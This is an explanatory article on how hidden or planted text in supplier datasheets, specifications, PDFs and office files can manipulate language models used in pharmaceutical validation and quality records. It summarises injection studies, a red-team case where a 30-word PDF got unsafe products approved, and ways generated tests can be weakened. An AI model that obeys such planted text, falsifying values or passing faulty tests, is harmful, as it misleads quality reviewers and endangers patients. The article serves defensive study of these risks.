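# Manipulation of LLM-based validation and quality assurance in regulated industries

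## What LLM-based validation is and how an attack on it differs from a data breach

In the manufacture of medicines and medical devices, validation is documented proof that a system or process does what its makers intend. Testing the finished product cannot supply that proof alone, because a laboratory destroys the vials it samples and must infer the state of the rest of the batch from evidence that the process, equipment and software behaved as designed. The rules that require this evidence are collectively called GxP, for "good practice", where the x stands for the activity. The best known is good manufacturing practice (GMP). Computer system validation (CSV) is the part of validation that covers software.

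LLM-based validation uses large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for some of this work. A model may draft a test, copy figures from a production record, sort complaints, or suggest whether a result counts as a pass. Its instructions and the documents it reads are both in ordinary language, and many of those documents come from outside the company. Someone who can add text to one of them may therefore be able to change what the finished proof shows without stealing data or stopping machines.

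### From requirement to approval

For example, validating software that monitors refrigerators of a vaccine that must stay between 2 and 8 °C begins with a user requirements specification (URS). The URS states what the system must do, and engineers derive the tests from it. One line might require an alarm whenever the temperature rises above 8 °C. Installation qualification (IQ) then confirms that the right sensors and software version are in place. Operational qualification (OQ) checks each function against its specification under set conditions, for example by warming a sensor past the limit and waiting for the alarm. Performance qualification (PQ) confirms that the whole system works in routine use, with real stock and the staff who will run it. A traceability matrix links every requirement to the test that covers it, so an inspector can find the evidence for any line of the URS.

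If the alarm does not sound, staff must open a deviation, the formal record of a departure from a specification or procedure. Deviations also arise in production, and *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) gives as examples a contaminated raw material at the goods entrance, a test result outside its limits and a machine that fails mid-batch. An investigator looks for the cause, and the company draws up a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan. The investigator may not approve the plan, so that a second person reviews every serious decision. The company's quality unit, which has the authority to accept or reject a procedure, record or batch, gives final approval.

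All of this depends on trustworthy records, which the industry defines with the acronym ALCOA+. A record should be attributable to a person and a time, legible, contemporaneous with the event, original, accurate, complete, consistent, enduring and available. Electronic systems support these principles with individual logins, electronic signatures and an audit trail that records who created, changed or deleted what, and when.

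### Where language models enter

LLM-based validation is attractive because of the volume of paper to review. A batch manufacturing record, the full history of one production run, often exceeds 100 pages. In *From Paper to Structured JSON*, Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026) say the quality review of one record takes about three hours, which comes to 3,600 hours a year for a plant that makes 100 batches a month. The three, who work for the quality software vendor MasterControl, built an LLM system that turns such records into structured data and tried it on three real records of 15 to 66 pages. In their worked example, the composite confidence score was 89 per cent, which they label "excellent". Field-level accuracy on the same document was 79 per cent, so about one field in five fell short by that measure, which a reader could not tell from the composite score alone.

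In September 2026, the consultant Frank Henrichmann explained to O'Connell, in *Building Trust In AI For Computerized System Validation*, how an LLM drafts tests. The model receives an approved requirement, the functional and design specifications, the risk assessment, the system's configuration and the company's templates. From these it drafts a test case with preconditions, steps, expected results and acceptance criteria. Henrichmann is relaxed about outputs that a person can check against their source, such as a list of requirements that lack a test, but much less relaxed about conclusions, such as whether the evidence is adequate for the requirement or whether a deviation is significant. A model that scores, compares, or passes and fails other outputs to reach such conclusions is an LLM judge.

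Vladimirov (2025) built a test generator of this kind from five cooperating LLM agents for a master's dissertation at Griffith College, *Evaluating Efficiency Gains and Security of LLM-Driven Test Generation*. It turned 30 synthetic URS documents into OQ tests, taking an average of 7.4 minutes per document. The tests covered 96.7 per cent of the requirements, although only 76.7 per cent of runs finished end to end, against a target of 90. Coverage here means that a requirement has a test, but that test may not catch a fault, and most of the trouble with manipulated validation comes from this gap.

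After a product goes on sale, patients, clinicians and companies send in reports of harm, which also have to be read. In a perspective titled *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), consider completeness checks, duplicate detection and the extraction of set fields increasingly suitable for automation. They leave experts to judge whether a drug caused the harm.

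The best-documented case of a company using AI for this kind of work is in an FDA warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The agency told the owner of a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, that the firm had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records and had failed to review them properly. The firm had also shipped drugs without validating its process. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never said that the law required validation.

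Survey evidence suggests wider but cautious use. *The validation industry in 2026* (Nagle, 2026) summarises a poll of 614 validation professionals by Kneat, which sells validation software. It found that 39 per cent were using or evaluating AI for GxP validation and 22 per cent were actively deploying it, while the share not considering it had fallen from 46 to 19 per cent in a year. Michael Sweeney of the engineering firm PM Group said his clients use AI for test scripts, traceability matrices, classifying deviations and failed tests, and checking documents before human review. He called these uses targeted and "not yet transformational". *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis* (Coyne, 2026) describes a working tool at Eli Lilly. A conventional algorithm groups deviations whose descriptions are close in meaning, an LLM names and describes each group, and experts decide whether the group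 matters. The LLM's part is small, but a bland name could still lead the experts to overlook a worrying group.

Promotional claims go well beyond this. PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026) quotes no wider evidence than the impression of one speaker, Rick Jaenisch of OpenBiopharma, that every large life sciences company is adopting such tools. Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents*, a notice for a white paper by the software vendor Qualio, describes this in its text only as "probably already happening". Arora's *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management* explains how Microsoft's Copilot can assemble an investigator's answers into a deviation report and claims much faster investigations at a contract laboratory, but gives no figures.

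The label "AI" also doesn't show whether a tool uses a language model. Anderson reports in *AI In Action* that Apotex cut nearly 1,600 hours a year of cleaning-validation reporting to one minute. The tool she describes fills 107 controlled templates from predefined statistical workflows, and her account mentions no language model. An attack that works by giving instructions to a model would not work on a tool of that design.

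Independent research is scarce. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* found that the evidence for LLMs in pharmaceutical quality work comes mainly from industry reports. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, describes much of the work in its field as proof-of-concept and only partly connected to real deployment. This suggests that LLMs are in use in regulated quality work, mostly for drafting and sorting, and that nobody has a reliable count of how many decisions depend on them.

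### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no right to instruct the model. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In an indirect injection, the text is in a document, image or record that the model reads for someone else, who may never notice it. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, gives the example of instructions inside an image attached to an email, where the attacker hopes that the software that processes attachments is less well defended than the main point of entry. It adds that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots. This applies to quality departments, which may have no public chatbot but regularly give their models PDFs, scans and spreadsheets.

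The weakness comes from how a model receives its input. An application built on an LLM combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document's contents into one long text. The model breaks this text into small units and computes a likely continuation from all of them together. Markers show where the document begins and ends, and developers train models to give the parts different authority, but this training only makes the model less likely to treat text in the document as an instruction. With database software, a programmer can send the command and the user's data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command, but an ordinary LLM offers no such guarantee.

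Validation documents pose an added difficulty because they consist largely of instructions. A user requirements specification (URS) lists what the system "shall" do, and a test procedure lists what to check and record. A model cannot ignore every instruction in the document, because its task requires acting on some of them. It has to distinguish legitimate requirements from illegitimate instructions, and the two may look much alike.

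### An attack on integrity

Security specialists classify harms to an information system by which of three goals they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information. Integrity means that the information and the decisions drawn from it are correct and free of improper change. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A data breach violates confidentiality, and ransomware that locks a factory's computers violates availability. An integrity attack makes information or a decision wrong, and it can do so without affecting confidentiality or availability.

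People who validate systems already worry about correctness as well as confidentiality. In the Kneat survey, the most common concerns about AI were accuracy (58 per cent), data security (50 per cent) and hallucinations, or fluent statements that a model has made up (45 per cent). In the discussion that Nagle summarises, a Kneat manager's advice on data security was to make sure that suppliers do not train their models on a company's data without its consent. This is a sensible way to protect confidentiality, but it would not stop a supplier's document from manipulating a model into skipping a test.

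Vladimirov argues that a validation script from a compromised LLM may have correct authentication, a full audit trail and valid electronic signatures, and still be "logically flawed in such a way as to destroy quality testing". In the refrigerator example, hidden text in a specification might lead the model to draft an alarm test that warms the sensor to 15 °C instead of just above 8 °C. The alarm sounds, the tester truthfully records a pass, and a qualified reviewer signs, so every entry in the audit trail is true. But the system may still stay silent at 9 °C, where the vaccine is already too warm.

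The dissertation is a student work that supports this claim by argument and a hypothetical example, in which an engineer submits a URS with instructions hidden in comment fields or metadata. The claim still holds, because it follows from what the controls record. A login shows who acted, an audit trail shows what changed and when, and a signature shows who accepted the result. None of them shows whether the test was good. In ALCOA+ terms, the record in the example is attributable, legible and contemporaneous, but it is inaccurate in the sense that it supports a false conclusion. Vladimirov goes further and finds every ALCOA+ principle under strain. He asks, for instance, to whom a text is attributable when several people's prompts have shaped it.

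A careless or dishonest engineer could always write a weak test and sign it, but that engineer needed an account on the system and left a name on the work. When validation relies on an LLM, the person who weakens the test may have no account and leave no name, and everyone named in the record may have acted honestly. The rule that one person investigates and another approves is also less effective if both rely on the same model's reading of the same document.

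### Who could attack, and what each can reach

The possible attackers differ mainly in which text they control.

- A supplier writes certificates of analysis, data sheets and manuals. The FDA letter faulted Purolea for relying on suppliers' certificates without checking how reliable the suppliers' tests were, so the habit of trusting such papers exists without any AI. A supplier with a substandard lot would want the model at the intake check to accept it. Reach: the checks on that supplier's goods.
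- A complainant, or anyone else who reports a problem with a product, writes free text that goes straight into an intake system. Someone who expects software to sort the reports could word an account to suit. The aim could be to inflate a complaint as easily as to bury one.
- An insider can edit requirements, batch records or deviation reports with a perfectly valid login. Vladimirov imagines a disgruntled employee whose inserted prompts produce scripts that appear to exercise critical quality attributes and in fact skip them.
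- A contractor under pressure to pass may have no wish to harm anyone. Firms that carry out qualification work for a manufacturer have deadlines, and they supply the logs, screenshots and reports that a model may later judge. For them a favourable verdict saves a repeat of the work.
- A software vendor writes the documentation from which a model derives tests of the vendor's own product, and so has an interest in gentle ones. If the vendor also supplies the model, its reach is far greater. Vladimirov notes that a compromised model corrupts a whole validation suite, where a single bad document spoils individual tests.
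- Someone with access to the pipeline's prompts can change the standing instructions, the templates or the reference documents that the model consults on every run. One altered line then affects all later work. If that person has the right to edit the prompts, this is strictly an abuse of authority and no injection at all, but the resulting record is just as false.

The outsiders on this list don't need to break in, because the company asks for their documents. But their influence is narrow and uncertain, because a supplier rarely knows which model will read a certificate or how its answer will be used. Insiders and vendors know much more about the pipeline, but there are far fewer of them.

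### Manipulation and ordinary error

A model can produce the same wrong record without an attacker. The Purolea case was one of omission and overreliance. Wu and colleagues report a pilot study in which an LLM without task-specific training extracted safety concepts from FDA drug reports. It scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 means that it found everything and added nothing false, while a smaller model trained for the task scored 0.54. The LLM's errors included invented positions in the text and confused labels. Wu and colleagues also warn that an LLM's summary can omit information that changes how a safety signal looks. Vladimirov gives an unsourced example of a model trained on both food and pharmaceutical texts that wrote taste and smell tests for a sterile injection. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the automatic classification of medical device reports, compared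 more than 20 models and found that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable proxy for its uncertainty, so reviewers cannot rely on it to identify doubtful answers.

Manipulation differs from such mistakes because an attacker chooses which result to target. Suppose a model wrongly passes one failing result in a hundred. If a plant has a single dangerous failure in a month, the model has a 99% chance of catching it. But if an attacker tries to get that particular failure passed, the average error rate is a poor guide to the outcome. Similarly, a company that tests its model's accuracy on a sample of ordinary documents measures only ordinary error, because none of those documents were meant to deceive the model.

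After an honest error, the company corrects the tool and looks for similar cases, but after a manipulation it must find out what else the same author's text has affected, which may include records with no visible fault. Investigators can seldom tell from the finished record which of the two happened. They need the exact text that the model read, including any hidden parts, and an audit trail that begins with the model's output will not contain it.

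### The pipeline in outline

Most of the arrangements that companies and researchers describe reduce to the same four stages, which the refrigerator software can illustrate.

1. Source document. The model reads the URS, the vendor's specification and perhaps a supplier's sensor certificate. Outsiders have the most direct access at this stage.
2. Generated test or record. The model drafts the alarm test, or in other settings a deviation report, a data extract or a complaint summary. An error or an instruction from the source now takes the form of the company's own document, in the company's own template.
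3. Verdict. A tester, an ordinary program or an LLM judge compares the result with the acceptance criterion and calls it a pass or a failure. A sound judge will pass a bad test if the test sets the wrong criterion, and a manipulated judge can pass a bad result from a good test.
4. Human approval. A member of the quality unit reads the package and signs. That person usually sees the output of the earlier stages, and may or may not open the source.

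Arora recommends letting the drafting tool consult past deviations and corrective actions so that new reports benefit from old ones. With this access, a false record that has been approved returns to the first stage of the chain as a source document, now bearing the company's own signature.

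## Hidden instructions in the documents a model works from

The pipeline begins with documents from outside the company, many of them in forms that ordinary software handles badly. For example, companies rely on safety data sheets (SDSs), in which manufacturers list a chemical's hazards, composition and protective measures, to comply with European and international chemical rules. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) reports that these sheets vary so much in structure, terminology and completeness that copying out the relevant fields by hand is slow, costly and prone to error. Bücheler and Watson (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, describe a similar problem with digital product passports, the life-cycle records that a European ecodesign regulation introduces. The data for a passport are in different formats across the systems of the company and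 its suppliers.

An LLM can handle this variety because it does not need a value to be at a fixed place on the page. For the same reason, a sentence planted anywhere in the document can change what the model writes in the record.

### From source document to record

Suppose a drug maker receives a batch of glass vials and uses an LLM to fill in the incoming-goods record. The LLM works from the supplier's datasheet and the notes of an inspector, who examined 80 vials and found 3 cracked.

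1. Conversion. A program called an extractor turns the files into plain text. It often discards colour, size and position, so white letters on a white page come out like any other text.
2. Assembly. The pipeline joins its standing instructions, a description of the required fields (the schema) and the extracted text into one prompt. Some pipelines also search a store of procedures, past records and supplier files, and add the passages that seem relevant. This is called retrieval, and it means that planted text can come from a file that nobody chose to submit.
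3. Generation. The model writes the record one field at a time. Anything in the prompt that bears on the number of cracked vials can affect that field, including the inspector's count and any planted sentence that contradicts it.
4. Format check. Ordinary code confirms that every field is present and holds the right kind of data. Both 0 and 3 are valid numbers of cracked vials, so a false count passes.

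The stored record then contains the false count but not the sentence that caused it.

### Five aims

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of such attacks on industrial records. It sorts planted text by five aims, which the vial record can illustrate.

| Aim | Effect on the vial record | Security goal violated |
|---|---|---|
| Override the task | The model drops the task and writes what the planted text dictates | Integrity, if the result passes for a real record; otherwise availability |
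| Suppress a finding | The record leaves out the cracked vials | Integrity |
| Falsify a value | The record gives 0 cracked vials instead of 3 | Integrity |
| Break the format | The record has extra or malformed fields that later software cannot process | Mainly availability |
| Leak data | The record includes a confidential price or reference number | Confidentiality |

Suppression and falsification are the most dangerous for validation because they leave a record that looks complete and normal. A broken format usually causes an error that somebody has to fix. But if a later program treats an unreadable defect field as empty, the lot will appear to have no defects.

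### The industrial records study

Watson's group tested five LLMs on six tasks involving safety data sheets, quality control records, digital product passports, standardised product descriptions, predictive maintenance and procurement. For each attack, they planted text either in the source document, where a supplier could put it, or in the prompt after the document. They report that 65.1 per cent of the 3,000 attacks succeeded.

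The appended attacks succeeded in 73.2 per cent of cases and those in the document in 57.0 per cent. Quality control was among the most vulnerable tasks, with a success rate of 70.4 per cent. Falsification in the appended text succeeded most often throughout, and override requests in the document succeeded least often. Attempts to break the format succeeded in 61 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Watson and colleagues think these rates would have been higher without a line in the schema that forbids extra fields.

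Suppression varied most between tasks, succeeding in 27 per cent of attempts in predictive maintenance but 78 per cent in quality control. Watson and colleagues suggest that missing information may be more noticeable in some tasks than in others. The high rate in quality control is a problem for validation, because a quality control record exists largely to report defects, and a reader cannot easily tell an omitted defect from one that never occurred.

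Success rates varied even more between models, from 10.7 per cent for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7 per cent for the least resistant. If each model faced the same number of attacks, the four other than Claude averaged about 79 per cent, so the headline figure mostly reflects the weaker models. But even Claude produced false values in 45 per cent of falsification attempts. If the five aims also had equal shares of the trials, attacks with the other four aims succeeded against it only about 2 per cent of the time.

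### How reliable the figures are

The published description gives 150 baseline runs, two routes, five aims and three variants of each attack, which multiply to 4,500 trials, not the stated 3,000. Two variants would give the stated total. The overall success rate is exactly midway between the rates for the two routes, so the percentages are consistent with each other.

It is also unclear which model was most resistant, because the results table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the text lists Sonnet 5. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, so what the result implies about current models depends on which one was tested. The paper's appendix refers to a GitHub repository with the code, documents and results, which might answer both questions, but a search in December 2026 did not find it.

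Watson and colleagues used synthetic documents, so their results may not carry over to a real batch record of 100 pages or more. They also scored success by searching for marker strings, pieces of text that should appear in the output only if the attack works. This method is quick and consistent, but it can misclassify a careful answer. In one procurement task, the planted instruction was to change a quoted price to 0.01 US dollars. Claude used the true total of $11,040 and added a warning that included the false price. A reviewer would want this answer, but a program that searched the whole output for the false price would count it as a successful attack. The 45 per cent figure could therefore be too high, since Claude was one of the models that sometimes reported an attack as well as refusing it.

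In another run, the same model warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place in a supplier's document, and printed the number in the warning. A marker would correctly show a leak here, even though the model had noticed the problem.

An attacker who can append text to the prompt must already have access to the pipeline, which a supplier normally lacks, so the 57.0 per cent figure is more relevant to an ordinary supplier or contractor than the result for appended text. Watson and colleagues suggest that appending works better because the text is closer to the point where the model begins its answer. Another possible reason is that text outside the document looks like a legitimate instruction from the operator. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the appended text was both later in the prompt and outside the document. If position is the reason, a planted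 file that retrieval adds at the end of the prompt might gain some of the same advantage, but neither route in the study involved retrieval.

### Newer models and planted commands

Three of the five models in the study were small and old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for 13 leading models in a public competition. The 464 participants planted text in material such as emails, code files and web pages. An attempt succeeded only if the text made the model both take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in the final reply. Roughly 3 per cent of attempts succeeded (8,648 of about 272,000). The rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

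Models have improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection.

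Progress against hidden instructions is uneven across the industry. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average. The rate was 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5-Nano, so a company can't infer a model's resistance to these attacks from its size or general ability.

These rates are not directly comparable with 65.1 per cent. An attacker in the competition had to trigger a particular action and hide it, whereas Watson and colleagues needed only a marker in a document. The competition also gave attackers advantages that a supplier would rarely have, such as being able to see the preceding conversation and adjust an attack after watching it fail. Together, the results suggest that the best current models rarely obey a planted command, but they are much less informative about how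 models handle a plausible false value in a technical document.

### Why false values get through

A false value planted in a datasheet may look like an ordinary correction, whereas a command to abandon the task looks out of place. Technical documents often contain revised limits, errata, and retest results that replace earlier ones, and a model must adopt these changes to produce an accurate record. If a planted sentence is worded like one of these corrections, the model has little reason to reject it based on the wording.

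The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark built at Amazon. In its 90 cases, an agent does office work, maintains software or settles disputes in an online marketplace. In one case, a buyer is due a refund of $899.99 and wants $1,074.99. The buyer plants text in the evidence to get the larger sum in one of six ways, such as asking for it outright, citing a false policy or stating that the larger sum is the authorised one. The harmful outcome is the same whichever way the buyer uses, so the benchmark isolates the effect of the argument.

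Across five models, only some disguises made a request more likely to succeed, and the differences were modest. Outright requests succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for false rules, 19.0 per cent for false claims about which actions were possible, and 18.6 per cent for false statements of fact. Warnings of false consequences (13.7 per cent) and misleading explanations of a displayed figure (12.4 per cent) did slightly worse than outright requests.

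The difference in warnings between types of attack may matter more. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an outright request, it explicitly identified the manipulation 69.2 per cent of the time. The only other model whose responses Amazon's researchers analysed in this way was GLM-5, and both models were least likely to identify the manipulation when it used false facts or false explanations of a figure. So even when such an attack fails, the reviewer may never learn that someone tried it.

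These rates are all well below those in the industrial study. One likely reason is that the user's request in every Amazon case specified which record or procedure settled the matter, so the model could check the planted claim against it. A model that fills in a record from a single datasheet has no other source to check the claim against.

In the Amazon benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish injections from lies. They call planted text an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if it contains no command. Suppose the vial supplier writes in its datasheet that the drug maker now accepts more cracked vials per lot. This is an injection, because the drug maker sets that limit. If the supplier lies about the thickness of its own glass, this is ordinary misinformation, because the datasheet is the proper source for that figure.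 A model that resisted every injection would still record the false thickness, and only independent evidence, such as a measurement or a second source, could expose it.

In another experiment, reported in *Render Before Reading* (2026), attackers found a similar disguise by trial and error. They added their request to the end of what looked like a routine invoice. This simple text worked against more models than elaborate messages that claimed special authority, and it succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, where the elaborate ones often failed. The experimenters caution that the contrast does not establish a general explanation.

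### Files that look different to people and models

An attacker can also mislead a model without planting any instruction, by exploiting the first step of the pipeline, which converts the file to text. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li found 19 places in such files where at least one extractor picks up text that a person cannot normally see, and 12 where at least one drops text that a person can see.

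Li built five misleading files from these. One was a compliance report with a hidden sentence that claimed a security certification. Another was an equipment manual that gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, only in the page footer, which several extractors skip. A spreadsheet displayed a total of $1,000 but stored it as 1,000,000. A fourth file had the hidden letters "un" in front of "authorized". The fifth was a slide with text boxes arranged so that an extractor would reverse the parties to a contract clause.

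In October 2026, Li gave the files to eight chat assistants and coding agents, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They adopted the false reading without comment in 64 per cent of 400 trials. Li then gave the extracted text of four of the files directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. All three gave the false answer every time, but always gave the correct answer when the text came from a clean version of the file. Models that were better at resisting commands would still have given the false answer, because it followed from the text they received.

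The software around the model made a large difference. Claude's chat assistant adopted the false reading in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for the coding agent Claude Code, which opened the file and inspected its parts. A company that tests a model through one product therefore learns little about how the same model behaves in another. Li also points out that a misleading file in a retrieval store can affect the answers other users later receive.

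The same faults can occur without an attacker. In a sample of real files, mostly from governments, 56 per cent of Word documents had text in a footer and 7 per cent contained hidden text. In 7 per cent of spreadsheets, a displayed value differed materially from the stored one. If a validation team's extractor skips footers, it could omit a limit stated in a manual that nobody has tampered with, and the tests the model derives from the extracted text would not cover that limit.

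PDF files have a similar weakness. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) took PDFs of very simple sums and added a line telling the model which answer to give. GPT-4o generally obeyed the line even in white text on a white page. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the white text but often followed the same line in black, and three models designed to reason before they answer mostly resisted the white text. None of the models could see the white text in screenshots of two of the files. The test used only four sets of sums, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work now.

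### Evidence from real use

Most evidence of people planting text for their own benefit comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ for text hidden from human readers and found it in 2,030, or about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of these contained no instructions, only extra material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before LLM screening. In the longer-running of the study's two sets of résumés, the share with hidden text was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent up to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in late 2025.

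The study measured how common hidden text is, but not whether it helped anyone get a job. Like job applicants, suppliers write documents for a gatekeeper and benefit from a favourable reading. If they behave similarly, quality departments would see false or padded data more often than commands to the model.

A contract under review, like a validation document, comes from a party with an interest in the outcome and is full of legitimate instructions. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, found few documented attacks in real contracts and had to construct their own for testing. They note that automated contract review is still fairly new, which is also true of LLM-based validation.

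The closest case to validation is a security company's account of its own work for an unnamed client. Shinobi Security's *How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment* (2026) describes a test of a global retailer's system for checking laboratory reports. Suppliers upload a report as a PDF, and an LLM extracts the order and product numbers and states whether the product passed. Other software uses these answers to decide whether the product can ship. After several attempts that failed or only partly worked, the testers submitted a PDF with no laboratory data, just a few plain sentences asserting the results they wanted. The system recorded a valid order number and a passed safety test.

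Only the check on the laboratory's name failed, probably because the PDF did not mention an accredited laboratory. Shinobi sells this kind of testing and no independent party has confirmed its account, but the method is consistent with the laboratory evidence. The successful text consisted of false statements and contained no command to ignore anything. Anyone who opened the file would have seen at once that it was not a laboratory report, but the text did not need to be invisible because the system could approve the document before a person looked at it.

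## Generated tests that pass a faulty system

When a model drafts a test, a mistake or a planted sentence in a source document can produce a test that a faulty system passes. A weak test can do more damage than a false value in a record, which usually misstates one batch or delivery, because a company runs the test to show that a system works and then relies on that system for years.

Vladimirov's dissertation contains a useful example, an autoclave that sterilises its load with pressurised steam. It has five requirements:

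- The autoclave must hold 121 °C ± 1 °C for at least 15 minutes.
- It must record the temperature at least once a minute.
- If the temperature leaves the range, it must raise an alarm and abort the cycle.
- It must store the data with an audit trail.
- It must produce a report when the cycle ends.

### From requirement to test

*AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026), a survey of 26 studies, describes how software breaks a requirement into the fields of a test case. For the temperature requirement, the precondition is an autoclave that is ready to run, the action is a sterilisation cycle, and the expected result is 15 minutes of readings between 120 and 122 °C. The model then writes these fields out as a procedure for a tester to follow or a script for a computer to run.

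The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether an observed result counts as a pass. In this case, the rule is that every reading must be within 1 °C of 121 °C. The rest of the test only produces the readings that the rule is applied to.

An oracle can be too weak even if the test exercises the whole program. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only whether the result is in order can run every line of the program and still pass when the function has altered the original.

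If a model derives the oracle, or expected result, from the software itself, the test will confirm whatever the software does, including its faults. Liang and colleagues point out that this remains true when the model sees only a description derived from the software. A vendor's manual may be such a description. If the controller lets the temperature vary between 118 and 124 °C and the manual gives that range as normal, a test based on the manual will pass the controller.

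Vladimirov prints the test that GPT-4 generated for the autoclave. It works as follows:

1. Start a cycle and wait for the sterilisation phase.
2. Read the temperature from the autoclave every second for 15 minutes.
3. Fail the test if any reading differs from 121 °C by more than 1 °C.
4. Fail the test if less than 15 minutes have passed.
5. Otherwise, return a pass.

### What the generated test leaves unchecked

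This test covers only the first requirement. To test the alarm, an engineer would have to move the temperature just outside the range, for example to 119.5 °C, and confirm that the alarm sounds and the cycle stops. GPT-4's test never does this, so an autoclave with a broken alarm would pass.

The duration check in step 4 cannot fail, because the script takes readings until its own clock shows 15 minutes and then checks whether 15 minutes have passed. It looks like a check in addition to step 3, but it doesn't test the autoclave. If the autoclave ended the phase early, step 3 would probably catch it because the chamber would cool.

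The readings also come from the autoclave's own sensor. If the sensor reads 3 °C too high, the script will get a reading of 121 °C when the chamber is at 118 °C. Vladimirov lists what a validation engineer would need to add to the test, including a calibration certificate for the sensors, which would help with this problem. The list also includes screenshots, witness signatures, procedures for deviations and links to other documents, but no test of the alarm, so an engineer could add everything on it and still have no evidence that the alarm works.

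As printed, the script would also crash, because it makes two mistakes when loading Python's time functions. This is its least dangerous fault, since anyone who ran the script would notice it.

### How a test can lose its content

Nobody attacked GPT-4 in this example, but an attacker could aim for a similar result. Someone who wanted a faulty autoclave to pass could get the model to leave out the alarm test, or to write an assertion (a line that fails the test if a condition is false) whose condition is always true, and the document would still look like a test.

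The attacker could also get the model to record a result for a test that was never run. The last line of GPT-4's script returns a pass, and a script containing only that line would return one without starting the autoclave. A model that writes up results in prose can just as easily enter "pass" beside a step that nobody performed. The retailer's system in Shinobi Security's account made a similar mistake when it recorded a safety test as passed based on a PDF with no laboratory data.

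A widened tolerance is harder to notice because the test still runs and can still fail. In a hypothetical case, a sentence planted in a maintenance manual leads the model to allow 3 °C of variation instead of 1 °C. GPT-4's script sets the tolerance in a single place, so only one digit would change. The description at the top of the script could still list ± 1 °C, and a reviewer who reads only the description would approve the altered test.

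The consequences are easy to calculate. Engineers compare steam sterilisation cycles by converting each one to the equivalent number of minutes at 121.1 °C, a quantity called F0. For a constant temperature T in °C and a time t in minutes, the formula is:

F0 = t × 10^((T − 121.1)/10)

A drop of 10 °C therefore makes each minute a tenth as effective. The D-value is the number of minutes at 121.1 °C needed to kill 90 per cent of a given organism's spores, a one-log reduction. Dividing F0 by the D-value gives the total log reduction. The table assumes a D-value of 1.5 minutes and a cycle of 15 minutes.

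| Temperature held | Original test (± 1 °C) | Altered test (± 3 °C) | F0 | Reduction in spores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121.1 °C | Pass | Pass | 15.0 minutes | 10 logs |
| 120.0 °C | Pass | Pass | 11.6 minutes | 7.8 logs |
| 118.1 °C | Fail | Pass | 7.5 minutes | 5 logs |

The cycle at 118.1 °C passes the altered test but delivers only half the intended equivalent minutes. The difference in surviving spores is far larger. If a load starts with a million spores, a ten-log reduction leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any survive, while a five-log reduction leaves about ten survivors. The table also shows that the original tolerance allows a weaker cycle than intended, since a cycle at 120 °C meets the requirement with an F0 of only 11.6 minutes.

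A working alarm would abort the cycle at 118.1 °C, so the faulty cycle could reach routine production only if the alarm was also broken or had the same wide limits. But the generated test never checks the alarm, so the company would have no evidence that it works.

There seems to be no published experiment on how often planted text weakens a generated validation test. The closest evidence is the falsification of values in Watson and colleagues' study of industrial records. Models also take tolerances from documents, so a similar attack on tests is plausible, but the study's success rates may not carry over.

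### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests catch faults. Engineers make copies of the software, plant one known fault in each copy, and run the tests on all of them. They count a fault as caught if at least one test fails. Some changes make no difference to how the software behaves, such as storing 15 minutes as 900 seconds. No test could catch these, so the score leaves them out:

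Mutation score = faults caught ÷ (changes planted − changes that make no difference)

Suppose engineers plant 11 changes in a simulated copy of the autoclave's software. One is the harmless change from minutes to seconds, and the other ten are real faults.

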